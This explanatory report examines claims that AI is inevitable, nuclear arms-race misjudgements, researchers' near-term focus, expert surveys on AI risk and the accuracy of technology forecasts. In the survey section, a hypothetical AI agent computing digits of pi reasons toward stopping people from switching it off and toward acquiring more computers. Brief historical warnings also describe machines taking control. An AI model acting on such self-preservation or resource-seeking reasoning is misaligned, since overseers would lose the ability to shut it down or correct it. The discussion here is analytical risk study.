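The roadmap cannot explain the whole trend, because chips had been improving quickly for decades before the industry published one. Informal expectations may have had a similar effect in those years, but no chip industry developed without Moore's forecast, so there is nothing to compare. Physics also set limits. Chip makers expected clock speeds (the number of steps a chip performs each second) to keep rising, and Intel hoped to reach 10 gigahertz. In the mid-2000s, the heat from faster chips nearly stopped the rise at about 4 gigahertz.

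The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage* describes how requiring people to use AI can make its spread look unstoppable. Ohio State University now requires students to use AI, and Purdue University is requiring them to be competent with it to graduate. Graduates may well need the skill, but if someone later cites the number of AI users as proof that nobody could have stopped its spread, that number will include students who had no choice. The newsletter also calls it curious that people who think AI is inevitable work so hard to impose it. Besiroglu, for example, wants full automation "as fast as possible", according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025). If full automation comes early, efforts like his will be part of the reason.

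### Inevitability in the Senate and in manifestos

Legislators' beliefs matter because lawmakers can change the conditions under which companies compete. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, then sorted short passages of testimony into themes. Three ideas recurred: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that AI is inevitable, and that American companies must build it to protect American values.

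William Dally of Nvidia told the senators that AI could no longer be contained, because the methods are public and anyone can easily send software around the world. Altman said OpenAI could either give society time to adjust to its technology or build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once. He did not mention the option of not building the technology. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with no rules and hardly anyone to enforce the law.

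That was a reasonable prediction about companies. But Blumenthal was one of the few people who could have written the missing rules, so the outcome he treated as fixed depended partly on him. He had given up on a pause, but in September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed that developers of the most advanced models should need a licence. Leach therefore goes too far in concluding that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to dismiss any law that would slow or meaningfully shape AI.

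Leach also sees a contradiction in the industry's testimony, since companies called AI unstoppable but warned that strict regulation would hold it back. Both claims could be true if AI will be developed somewhere regardless, but strict regulation could end America's lead, which Dally wanted to preserve. The witnesses were also less overwhelmingly from the industry than Leach says. The study lists eight of the 21 as wholly in the technology industry and another five as partly or formerly in it. One of those five, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, had publicly called for a six-month pause.

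Oldenburg and Papyshev compared how three manifestos describe the future, society, science and people's power to change course. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that AI could wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen wants people to develop technology as fast as they can. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is concerned with the harm that AI does to marginalised people now. Oldenburg and Papyshev found that all three manifestos treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the writers' own remedy. MIRI proposes an international "off switch", Andreessen proposes free markets, and DAIR proposes research led by the communities that AI affects.

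MIRI's demand for a halt makes sense only if governments can bring one about, so it is a stretch to call its position determinism. A doctor who says that an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics is likewise not a fatalist. Still, readers who accept that there is one disaster and one remedy may overlook other options.

Neither study can show that talk of inevitability changed anyone's decisions. Oldenburg and Papyshev admit they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers. Leach thinks the senators took the idea from the industry, but Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that there was no way to put the genie in the bottle, before Dally's remark at the third. Senators and executives may have reached the same belief separately, because both could see the competition. A politician who opposes a pause for other reasons may also find inevitability a convenient explanation.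 An experiment would be better evidence. Researchers could give legislators' staff a briefing on AI, include a passage calling AI inevitable in a randomly chosen half of the copies, and compare the two groups' support for a pause.

### Two races that rested on mistakes

The history of nuclear weapons offers better evidence than speeches do, because the people involved recorded their reasons and historians can now check what rival countries were doing. In August 1939 Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt urging work on atomic energy because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*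 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) reports that Germany decided against an all-out effort that same month. German experts thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the labour and raw materials.

The Americans took more than two years to become sure that Germany was not close to building a bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, would not accept this while any doubt remained. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, he ordered an intelligence mission, Alsos, to find out how far the Germans had got. In November 1944 the mission's scientific leader concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon, and the Allies confirmed this in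 the spring of 1945. The Manhattan Project continued, and that August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme.

In the late 1950s many American experts believed in a "missile gap". They feared that the Soviet Union would soon have enough intercontinental missiles to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and two American intelligence papers in 1959 accepted as fact that mass production had begun (CIA, 1975). The essay *Are you really in a race?* reports that the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* records a more cautious estimate, in which the intelligence agencies thought the Soviets were unlikely to have more than 200 missiles on launchers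 by mid-1961. But *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* recalls that newspapers credited the Soviets with hundreds of launchers, and John F. Kennedy made the gap a major issue in his presidential campaign.

In September 1961 US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at the RAND Corporation, later put the number at four, against about forty American missiles. The United States was ahead by either count, but it still went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles.

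*Are you really in a race?* argues that fear of falling behind brought forward nuclear weapons by perhaps a decade and intercontinental missiles by about five years. Both figures are guesses, and the one for missiles looks doubtful because the United States was already testing an intercontinental missile in June 1957, months before the official report that claimed a gap. The fear may explain how quickly the United States built its missiles and how many it built, but not why it started building them.

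Mistaken fears have driven other races too. The Soviet Union built its secret biological weapons partly because it wrongly assumed that America would cheat on the treaty banning them. But the essay's examples were chosen because the fears were mistaken, so they cannot show how often such fears are wrong. Governments also underestimate their rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

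The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article accepts that the scientists were right to press for a bomb in 1942, given what they knew. If losing a race would be 50 times as bad as running it, and running it would prevent the loss, then any chance above 2% that the rival is racing justifies a start. The same reasoning makes it hard to stop, because intelligence agencies can rarely bring that chance down to zero. Anyone who reasons this way should also consider that racing can help others. Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, which let Moscow build its own bomb sooner. Rivals' progress may be even harder to judge in AI, since the article warns that a country can fake an advance fairly easily.

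### "Somebody else would have"

People also appeal to inevitability when they judge what they have already done. In 2023, after leaving Google, Hinton said he regretted his life's work because people could misuse AI. Fortune (2023) reports that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." When people asked why he worked on something dangerous, he used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work on the atomic bomb, as saying that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. McNicoll notes in *Geoffrey Hinton* that Hinton no longer gives that answer.

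The excuse that someone else would have done the work anyway is partly valid. If the other person would have done it just as soon and just as carefully, the person who did it hardly changed the outcome. An engineer whose company could hire an equally good replacement next week is less responsible for the arrival of AI than the company's founder, who is harder to replace.

Hinton's excuse that someone else would have done the work if he hadn't is fairly weak, because he worked on neural networks for decades when few others did. Ignorance is a better defence, since in the 1980s he could hardly have known how people would use neural networks in the 2020s. People who join a frontier developer today can't use that defence, because they have heard the warnings.

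The excuse also covers only what a rival would have done anyway. A company that skips a safety test cannot defend this by saying a rival would have built the same model, unless the rival would have skipped the test too. The excuse does not cover refusing a joint halt either. A company can fairly say that stopping alone would achieve little, but it could still offer to stop if the others do.

Philosophers disagree about whether people are excused for contributing to a harm that would have happened without them. Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George, who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and work faster. Anyone who judges actions only by their results should tell George to accept. Williams thought this reasoning ignored George's integrity, because people have a special responsibility for what they do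 themselves.

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum took a similar view in the 1970s, calling the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". The Convivial Society quotes his story of a university officer who admitted that the university could have taken a moral stand, but asked what good that would have done. Weizenbaum replied that the good of a moral act is in the act itself.

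Someone who is easy to replace in a job can still do a lot of good by leaving it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944, once it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. He was the only scientist to do so, and his departure probably didn't delay the bomb at all. But he then spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons, which the physicist who replaced him might never have done.

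### When the constraint is real

Sometimes people can't prevent a technology, and those who refuse to admit it make worse policy. If several other countries are certain to develop some kind of AI, a country that bans it gives up much of its influence over how they do so and still has to live with the results. American officials who thought they could contain encryption mainly hurt American exporters. Politicians who are sure they can stop AI from replacing workers may fail to plan for unemployment. People who accept that automation is coming can work on deciding who owns the machines and who gets the gains.

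A government that tries to stop an unstoppable technology will waste money and prepare too little, but at least it will see that it has failed. If a government wrongly assumes that a technology is unstoppable and never tries to stop it, it may never discover the mistake, because nobody will have tested whether restraint would work. When it is unclear whether a technology can be stopped, this is a reason to try restraint in a form that does little harm if it fails. For example, a government could pass a six-month pause that takes effect only when rival countries pass one too, and meanwhile prepare for AI as if they never will.

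## How near-term focus limits what AI researchers foresee

Restraint also requires someone to see a danger while there is still time to act. The people who build AI are the obvious candidates, but Hinton doubts that most of them are looking for dangers. In August 2025 he told Rogelberg that the owners of AI companies pursue research for short-term profits, while researchers work on problems they are curious about. He said researchers start with "little goals", such as getting a computer to recognise things in images or generate convincing videos, rather than by asking what the future of humanity will be.

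Hinton spent decades in universities and ten years at Google, so he knows both academic and corporate labs. But he was describing what motivates researchers, which is different from what they can foresee.

### Focus, ignorance, indifference and pressure

Suppose an engineer spends a year improving a program that generates videos, and soon after its release criminals use it to impersonate people's relatives and ask for money. If she was busy fixing errors such as six-fingered hands, and would have thought of fraud at once if anybody had asked, the cause was near-term focus. If she knew so little about fraud that a week's thought would not have helped, the cause was ignorance. If she expected the fraud and didn't mind, it was indifference. If she did mind, but her employer released the program anyway because a rival was about to release its own, it was commercial pressure.

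These causes often occur together, since a company in a hurry rewards people who concentrate on the next release. Time to think and outside advice can help with near-term focus and ignorance, but they would achieve little if the engineer's employer had already decided to ignore the answer.

People who focus on the near term can name likely harms when asked but seldom think about them otherwise, a pattern that a study can look for.

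### Merton's five causes

In a 1936 essay, Merton, who later studied multiple discovery, gave five reasons why actions have effects that nobody expected. The table applies them to AI.

| Merton's cause | What goes wrong | Possible example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | People lack the knowledge to predict an effect | Programmers who know little about schools build a tool that pupils use to cheat |
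| Error | People reason badly, often by assuming that what worked before will work again | A company tests its agents only in the ways it tested its chatbots |
| Imperious immediacy of interest | People want the immediate result so much that they consider nothing else | A team thinks only about beating a rival's score |
| Basic values | People feel bound to act whatever the results | A scientist publishes a dangerous method because science should be open |
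| Self-defeating prediction | A forecast changes what people do and so makes itself false | Warnings about fake videos make voters too suspicious to fall for them |

Merton called near-term focus the "imperious immediacy of interest." He thought people with this focus could still be rational. They may choose the best means to the result they want, but the same action also affects things they weren't thinking about. He also pointed out that gathering knowledge takes time and energy that people need for other things. Some near-term focus is therefore necessary to get anything done, and it becomes a serious fault only when the possible harm is large and a little thought would have revealed it.

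Oppenheimer's remark about "technically sweet" work shows a different effect of the same interest. He made it at his 1954 security clearance hearing, while explaining how his view of the hydrogen bomb had changed. In 1949 he and other government scientific advisers had opposed a crash programme to build one, partly because it could kill so many civilians. The design at the time also looked unworkable. Two years later Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design, and Oppenheimer stopped objecting. He testified that people go ahead with such work and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded.

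So Oppenheimer had foreseen the danger and described it in writing, but the better design persuaded him to put off the argument until the bomb existed. He gave this account while defending himself against the charge that he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb, so he may have exaggerated how readily he came to support it. If his account is right, near-term focus can do harm even when researchers foresee the dangers, because they postpone acting on them.

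### How research work narrows attention

Interviews offer some evidence of what researchers think about while they work. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists, nine of whom worked mainly in AI, from ten North American research universities. All 20 did applied research that had led, or could lead, to systems for the general public. Eighteen said that their work had already had unintended consequences.

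All 20 thought researchers should consider such consequences throughout a project, but none did so on their own initiative. They considered them when a grant application or conference required it, when the subject came up in conversation, or after something had gone wrong. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none. The two main barriers, according to Do and colleagues, are that researchers have no established method for anticipating consequences and that academia rewards fast progress and publication.

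Near-term focus would produce this pattern, although 20 interviews cannot show how common it is. People who know that an interview is about ethics have more reason to overstate their concern than to understate it. All 20 interviewees were academics, so the study is weak evidence about frontier developers, where commercial pressure is greater and staff may have colleagues whose job is to think about risk. The interviewees lacked knowledge as well as time. One new professor felt responsible for consequences but "incredibly ill-equipped" to do anything useful about them.

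Publication incentives are the easiest part of the problem to quantify. One interviewee said that AI researchers can start a project and have a written paper three months later. At that speed, a researcher writes four papers a year, or about three and a half if they spend two more weeks on each project studying its possible effects. The researcher alone gives up those two weeks, while strangers get most of the benefit. New faculty members most need the papers, and a senior professor in the study said they also have the least time for such questions.

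Division of labour also narrows attention. One team collects the data for a large AI model, another designs the network and a third makes it run faster on the chips. Each can do its work well without anyone considering how the finished model will affect schools or newspapers. The interviewees had also divided up the job of looking ahead, and left gaps. Students relied on their advisers to spot problems, while several professors believed that ethics courses had prepared the students. Some interviewees relied on the university boards that approve research on human subjects. But those boards protect the people who take part in a study, and the American rules specifically exclude wider effects on society from their review.

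Many interviewees also thought their work too preliminary to hurt anyone, though none could say at what stage it would need closer examination for risks. One researcher had released a demonstration and expected few people to try it. The public sent it more than a million inputs meant to make it fail, and the researcher spent nights fixing it and answering complaints.

Fast feedback may matter even more than either of these pressures. AI researchers compare their systems on benchmarks, shared tests that produce a score, and an experiment can yield a new score in hours or days. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which researchers value performance, so work that raises scores attracts others, who then pursue scores too. Effects on jobs or public trust take years to appear and are hard to trace to one project. A researcher may therefore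 learn thousands of times what raises a score but almost never whether their expectations about society were right, and could become a superb engineer without getting any better at foreseeing social effects.

### What influential papers leave out

Published papers show which subjects researchers can ignore and still succeed. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Both conferences cover machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. The team read each paper's main sections sentence by sentence and recorded what it presented as valuable.

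Ninety-eight of the papers did not mention any possible harm. Of the other two, one mentioned the possibility and one discussed it. Sixty-eight named no social need that the work might serve, while 96 praised performance. Birhane and colleagues were especially struck that papers on identifying people in images, swapping faces and synthesising video did not mention harms, because other researchers had already written a good deal about surveillance and fakes. Convincing video was one of Hinton's little goals, and its misuse was not hard to foresee.

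The audit covers only what authors wrote, and some may have worried privately. Conference papers are short, and authors fill them with what reviewers reward. All of the papers also appeared before 2020, when NeurIPS began asking authors for statements on wider impact. Still, commercial pressure cannot be the main reason that only two papers in the whole sample mentioned harm. The share of papers with company-affiliated authors rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019, but with so few mentions overall, researchers must have been nearly as silent about harm in the earlier years.

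### Unfamiliar ideas or disagreement?

Researchers who do think about the long run may not know what others have written about it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but many did not know the main arguments for expecting such risks.

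One of those arguments is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals. Suppose someone tells a capable AI agent to calculate as many digits of pi as it can. It can't calculate anything once it is off, so it has a reason to stop people switching it off, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. More computers would also help, so it has a reason to acquire them. An agent whose goal was to cure a disease would have reason to do both things too.

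Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that more had. The 21% are those who said they knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and the remaining 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with this literature than from disagreement with it. Some of the results are consistent with this. Among people who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

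But the link between knowledge and worry is mostly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risk was −0.23. Squared, that is about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in this opinion. Part of the correlation may come from the roughly ten respondents who were AI safety researchers, who knew the terms and were much more worried than the others. Worry could also lead to knowledge, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

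Field's survey randomly assigned each participant one of four passages to read. Three were warnings about technology and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for scepticism, the warnings should have changed some minds, but opinions barely changed. The test was weak, because each participant read only a short extract rather than the wider literature, and only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage.

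People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Of the experts, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in advanced AI, but only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence. At least 14% must therefore have accepted something close to its conclusion without knowing the term. It is also not strange for experts to have gaps, since 41% were just as unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard tool of machine learning.

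In the survey, 42% of respondents said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about. This forecast may be a bad one, but it gave them a reason to disagree with people who worry about AGI, and they could hold it while knowing those people's arguments. Yet 77% or 78% wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophe, so at least 19% must have held both views. An expert's agreement that colleagues should be concerned may therefore be weak evidence of how that expert spends their own working time.

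About a tenth of the people Field emailed answered the survey, and those already interested in the subject were probably more likely to respond, so the true level of familiarity is probably even lower. The results give outsiders a reason to discount a confident dismissal from an expert who has never encountered the argument, but they do not show that experts who know the argument foresee the future better. Testing that would require collecting dated predictions from both groups and later checking them against what happened.

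### What newer surveys add

A much larger survey gives little support to the idea that researchers think only about their next result. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 authors of AI papers, contacted in the summer of 2024. They asked each person which one thing about AI worried them most. Malicious use came first, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Only 3% named existential risk, the danger that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, and another 4% named alignment and control problems.

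Researchers named misinformation, unemployment, inequality and the concentration of power without a list to choose from, and all of these are systemic consequences. Like the computer scientists whom Do and colleagues interviewed, most could say what worried them when asked. O'Donovan and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which only 0.2% fell into the indifferent group, compared with 3.1% of the public.

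However, when O'Donovan and colleagues gave the researchers a list of possible harms, the researchers' top three concerns were the same as the British public's: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. This fits the suspicion that people who build AI understand the technology better than others do but are no better at foreseeing its effects on society. It could also mean that the public learned its worries from researchers through the news.

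The 3% figure is easy to misread, because a person who names misinformation as their greatest worry may still think extinction quite possible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. By Field's account, roughly 40% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a one-in-ten chance. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the organisation behind that survey focuses on existential risk and that the probabilities it asked for hide researchers' uncertainty. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics specialist quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, complained that the survey left out conferences on AI ethics. She ignored her own invitation and suspects that busy senior people often do the same. Nonresponse also weakens the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, who emailed nearly 100,000 authors and got usable answers from about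 4%.

Researchers' opinions may also have changed since 2024. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and frontier developers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. If AI systems can improve AI, each improvement may speed up the next. The 25 largely agreed that AI would turn from an assistant into an independent developer, but disagreed about what would happen then, and the academics were more doubtful about explosive growth. The sample is small, and the topic may have attracted people who already took it seriously. Even so, the interviews show that some leading researchers are thinking well beyond their current work.

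People who study risk don't agree on where to look either, so AI researchers given time to think about the future would get differing advice. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts each chose, from 24 kinds of harm, the three that most concerned them for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often, by 26.8% of the experts, and 23.5% chose the centralisation of power. If the experts had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have picked each kind.

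### Researchers who looked far ahead

Some of the earliest writers on thinking machines looked further ahead than most of their successors. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing said that machines which could think would soon outstrip human powers, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, wrote to the head of the American car workers' union in 1949 to warn that automatic factories could cause mass unemployment. In 1960 he warned that a machine might act too fast for anyone to interfere, so people had better be sure that the purpose they gave it was the one they really wanted. The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing, argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and added that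 the first such machine would have to be docile enough to tell us how to control it.

These warnings show that people who work closely on a technology can still foresee its distant effects. But the people remembered today are those whose concerns still seem important, and they were unusually broad thinkers. They also wrote before AI had benchmarks, large teams or products to release. The subject was much smaller then, which may have made it easier to think about as a whole.

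The early exchange also shows that experts can disagree about the long run without neglecting it. Arthur Samuel, who wrote a famous program that learned to play draughts, considered Wiener's warning and rejected it in a reply published in 1960, arguing that a machine has no will of its own and can only carry out what people have told it to do, directly or through its own procedures.

Concern about long-run risk also helped motivate the founding of some of today's frontier developers. Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he co-founded OpenAI later that year. In 2021 a group that included Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, partly because they wanted more attention to safety. Near-term focus does not describe these people well. They may have been wrong to think that building AI themselves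 would reduce the danger, but that would be a mistake about strategy, made after they had thought about the future at length.

In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) took up Good's old question. Its co-authors include Hinton himself, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They also include the philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek, so the builders did not rely on their own knowledge alone.

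People close to the work have information that others lack. Staff at a frontier developer can use a model months before its release, and they see failed experiments as well as those that made the news. This may be one reason so many employees signed the July 2026 letter on pacing. O'Donovan and colleagues add that people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step away. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found this pattern among people who worked on nuclear missiles. Engineers who designed the guidance systems knew how many assumptions lay behind the accuracy figures, while officials who only used the figures trusted them more. A government that wants to know how well a safety test works might therefore learn more from the person who runs it than from the company's chief executive.

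### Distant risks and present harms

Some critics make almost the opposite complaint to Hinton's, that prominent AI researchers look too far ahead and overlook the people AI is already hurting. O'Donovan and colleagues write that work on AI safety has favoured speculative, long-term risks over immediate ones that affect some groups more than others. They want researchers and policymakers to concentrate on harms that already concern the public, and to stop speculating about future ones. Researchers can study present harms directly, for example by interviewing people refused loans by a biased program, but they can't yet check forecasts about superhuman machines.

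The objection depends partly on whether concern about distant risks displaces concern about present ones. In survey experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. But research on distant risks can still displace research on present ones, because money and working hours are more limited than worry. If a laboratory's ten safety researchers all spend the year studying how an AI might escape human control, none of them can test it for bias.

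The critics are right that present harms deserve more attention, but that is no reason for researchers to stop looking ahead. If they wait until a harm is plain to the public, the technology may be too widespread to change. Nor were the researchers whose papers Birhane and colleagues audited distracted by distant catastrophes. They wrote about face recognition and synthetic video without mentioning surveillance or fakes, which were already problems. A researcher who thinks only about the next benchmark score will miss both the person refused a loan this year and the machine that resists control in twenty years.

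## How accurate expert forecasts of technology have been

Old forecasts are a more direct test of researchers' foresight than interviews about how they spend their time, because anyone can compare a dated prediction with what happened. The easiest forecasts to check are about what machines will be able to do and by when. Forecasts of how a technology will change society are harder to score, and someone who is good at one kind might be bad at the other.

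In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking moonshine. Leo Szilard read about the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. By 1942 a reactor in Chicago was running on one. Szilard was a physicist too, so the story doesn't show that experts can't see past their own work, though people tell it for that purpose. Rutherford was also right about the experiments he knew, which used far more energy than they released. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, complains that most arguments about long-range forecasts rest on anecdotes like this one, with optimists listing predictions that came true and pessimists listing blunders.

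### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply. To check this, a researcher can collect every event the forecaster gave a 70% chance, see whether about 70% of them happened, and do the same for her other probabilities.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the accuracy of a forecast of a yes-or-no event. It equals (*p* − outcome)², where *p* is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event that fails to happen scores 0.81. A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so anyone who averages more than 0.25 would have done better to say 50% every time.

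The formula also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but says *p*, her expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% expects a score of 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she says 100% to sound impressive.

A well-calibrated forecaster can still be useless. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and has an average score of 0.21, but she never helps anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Suppose a second forecaster says 60% on four days in ten and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 60% of the first group of days and 10% of the second. She is equally well calibrated, but her average score is better, at 0.15, because she can tell which days are more likely to be rainy, an ability researchers call discrimination.

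### What Tetlock found about political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasts. According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years and analysed more than 82,000 predictions. The experts typically gave a probability for each of three possible futures per question, so they probably answered closer to 27,000 questions. They made forecasts about countries both inside and outside their own field.

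Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, reprints the scores from Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. The table converts them into percentages. "Short-term" means one or two years ahead, and "longer-term" usually means three to five.

| Forecasts | Typical gap between stated chance and actual frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes that forecasters predicted |
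|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts, longer-term | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts, short-term | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, longer-term | 14 points | 13% |

Expertise made almost no difference to the accuracy of the forecasts Tetlock studied. Simple rules that assumed the recent past would continue beat the experts, and more sophisticated statistical models beat them by a wide margin, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Some people can't beat random guessing, Tetlock and Gardner write in *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It*. Experts who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily did better than those who explained everything with one big idea.

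The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Tetlock was too hard on the experts. The study left out questions that any specialist would find easy, so it could not measure how much more specialists know than other people. Tetlock has said that expert accuracy declined towards chance about five years out, but the scores fell less than that suggests, and much less than Muehlhauser had expected.

Tetlock's team later scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons but not at predicting border changes (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024, *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*). In a reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock and colleagues wrote that this result undercuts the common view that specialists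 can hardly beat well-informed generalists. A specialist in nuclear weapons knows which countries have reactors, engineers and a reason to want a bomb. Such knowledge stays useful for years, and knowledge of chips and algorithms might too.

These results may not carry over to technology. Technical trends can last for decades because engineers rarely forget how to make a faster chip, whereas a party that loses one election can win the next. That should make technology easier to predict. But forecasters can draw on thousands of past elections, and they have no past frequency to start from when predicting a new kind of machine.

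### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

In 1967 the military strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked eight experts to rate the accuracy of each forecast on a five-point scale. The experts judged about 45% to be accurate. They gave high marks to the forecasts of widespread computer use in business and satellite broadcasts received at home, and low marks to those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

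Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true. If they gave each forecast a 90% chance and 45% came true, their average Brier score was 0.45, against 0.25 for someone who said 50% every time. They may have been less sure than this, since the book says it does not attempt to predict the future. But they must have been more than 83% confident in the main list, because they gave chances as high as 83% to innovations on a separate "less likely" list.

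About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. Albright suggests that computers were already getting cheaper and more powerful at a steady rate in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. The chip industry's later efforts to keep up with Moore's law probably helped those forecasts come true.

### Why hit rates range from 14% to 76%

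Two later studies seem to conflict on the accuracy of long-range forecasts. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found success rates of 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and only 14% for longer ones. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) put accuracy at 76% for forecasts made in the 1990s about the year 2020.

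Much of the gap may come from how the studies scored forecasts. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the predicted year was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed by 2020. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that armies would have a certain robot by 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count that as a success. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because the robot would have had to appear between about mid-2012 and mid-2027.

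Fye's co-author Carie Mullins wrote up the same research for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense in 2012. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) explains that the research included only forecasts that named a technology, an event and a time frame. "Robotics will become more important" was too vague, because almost anything that happened later would confirm it.

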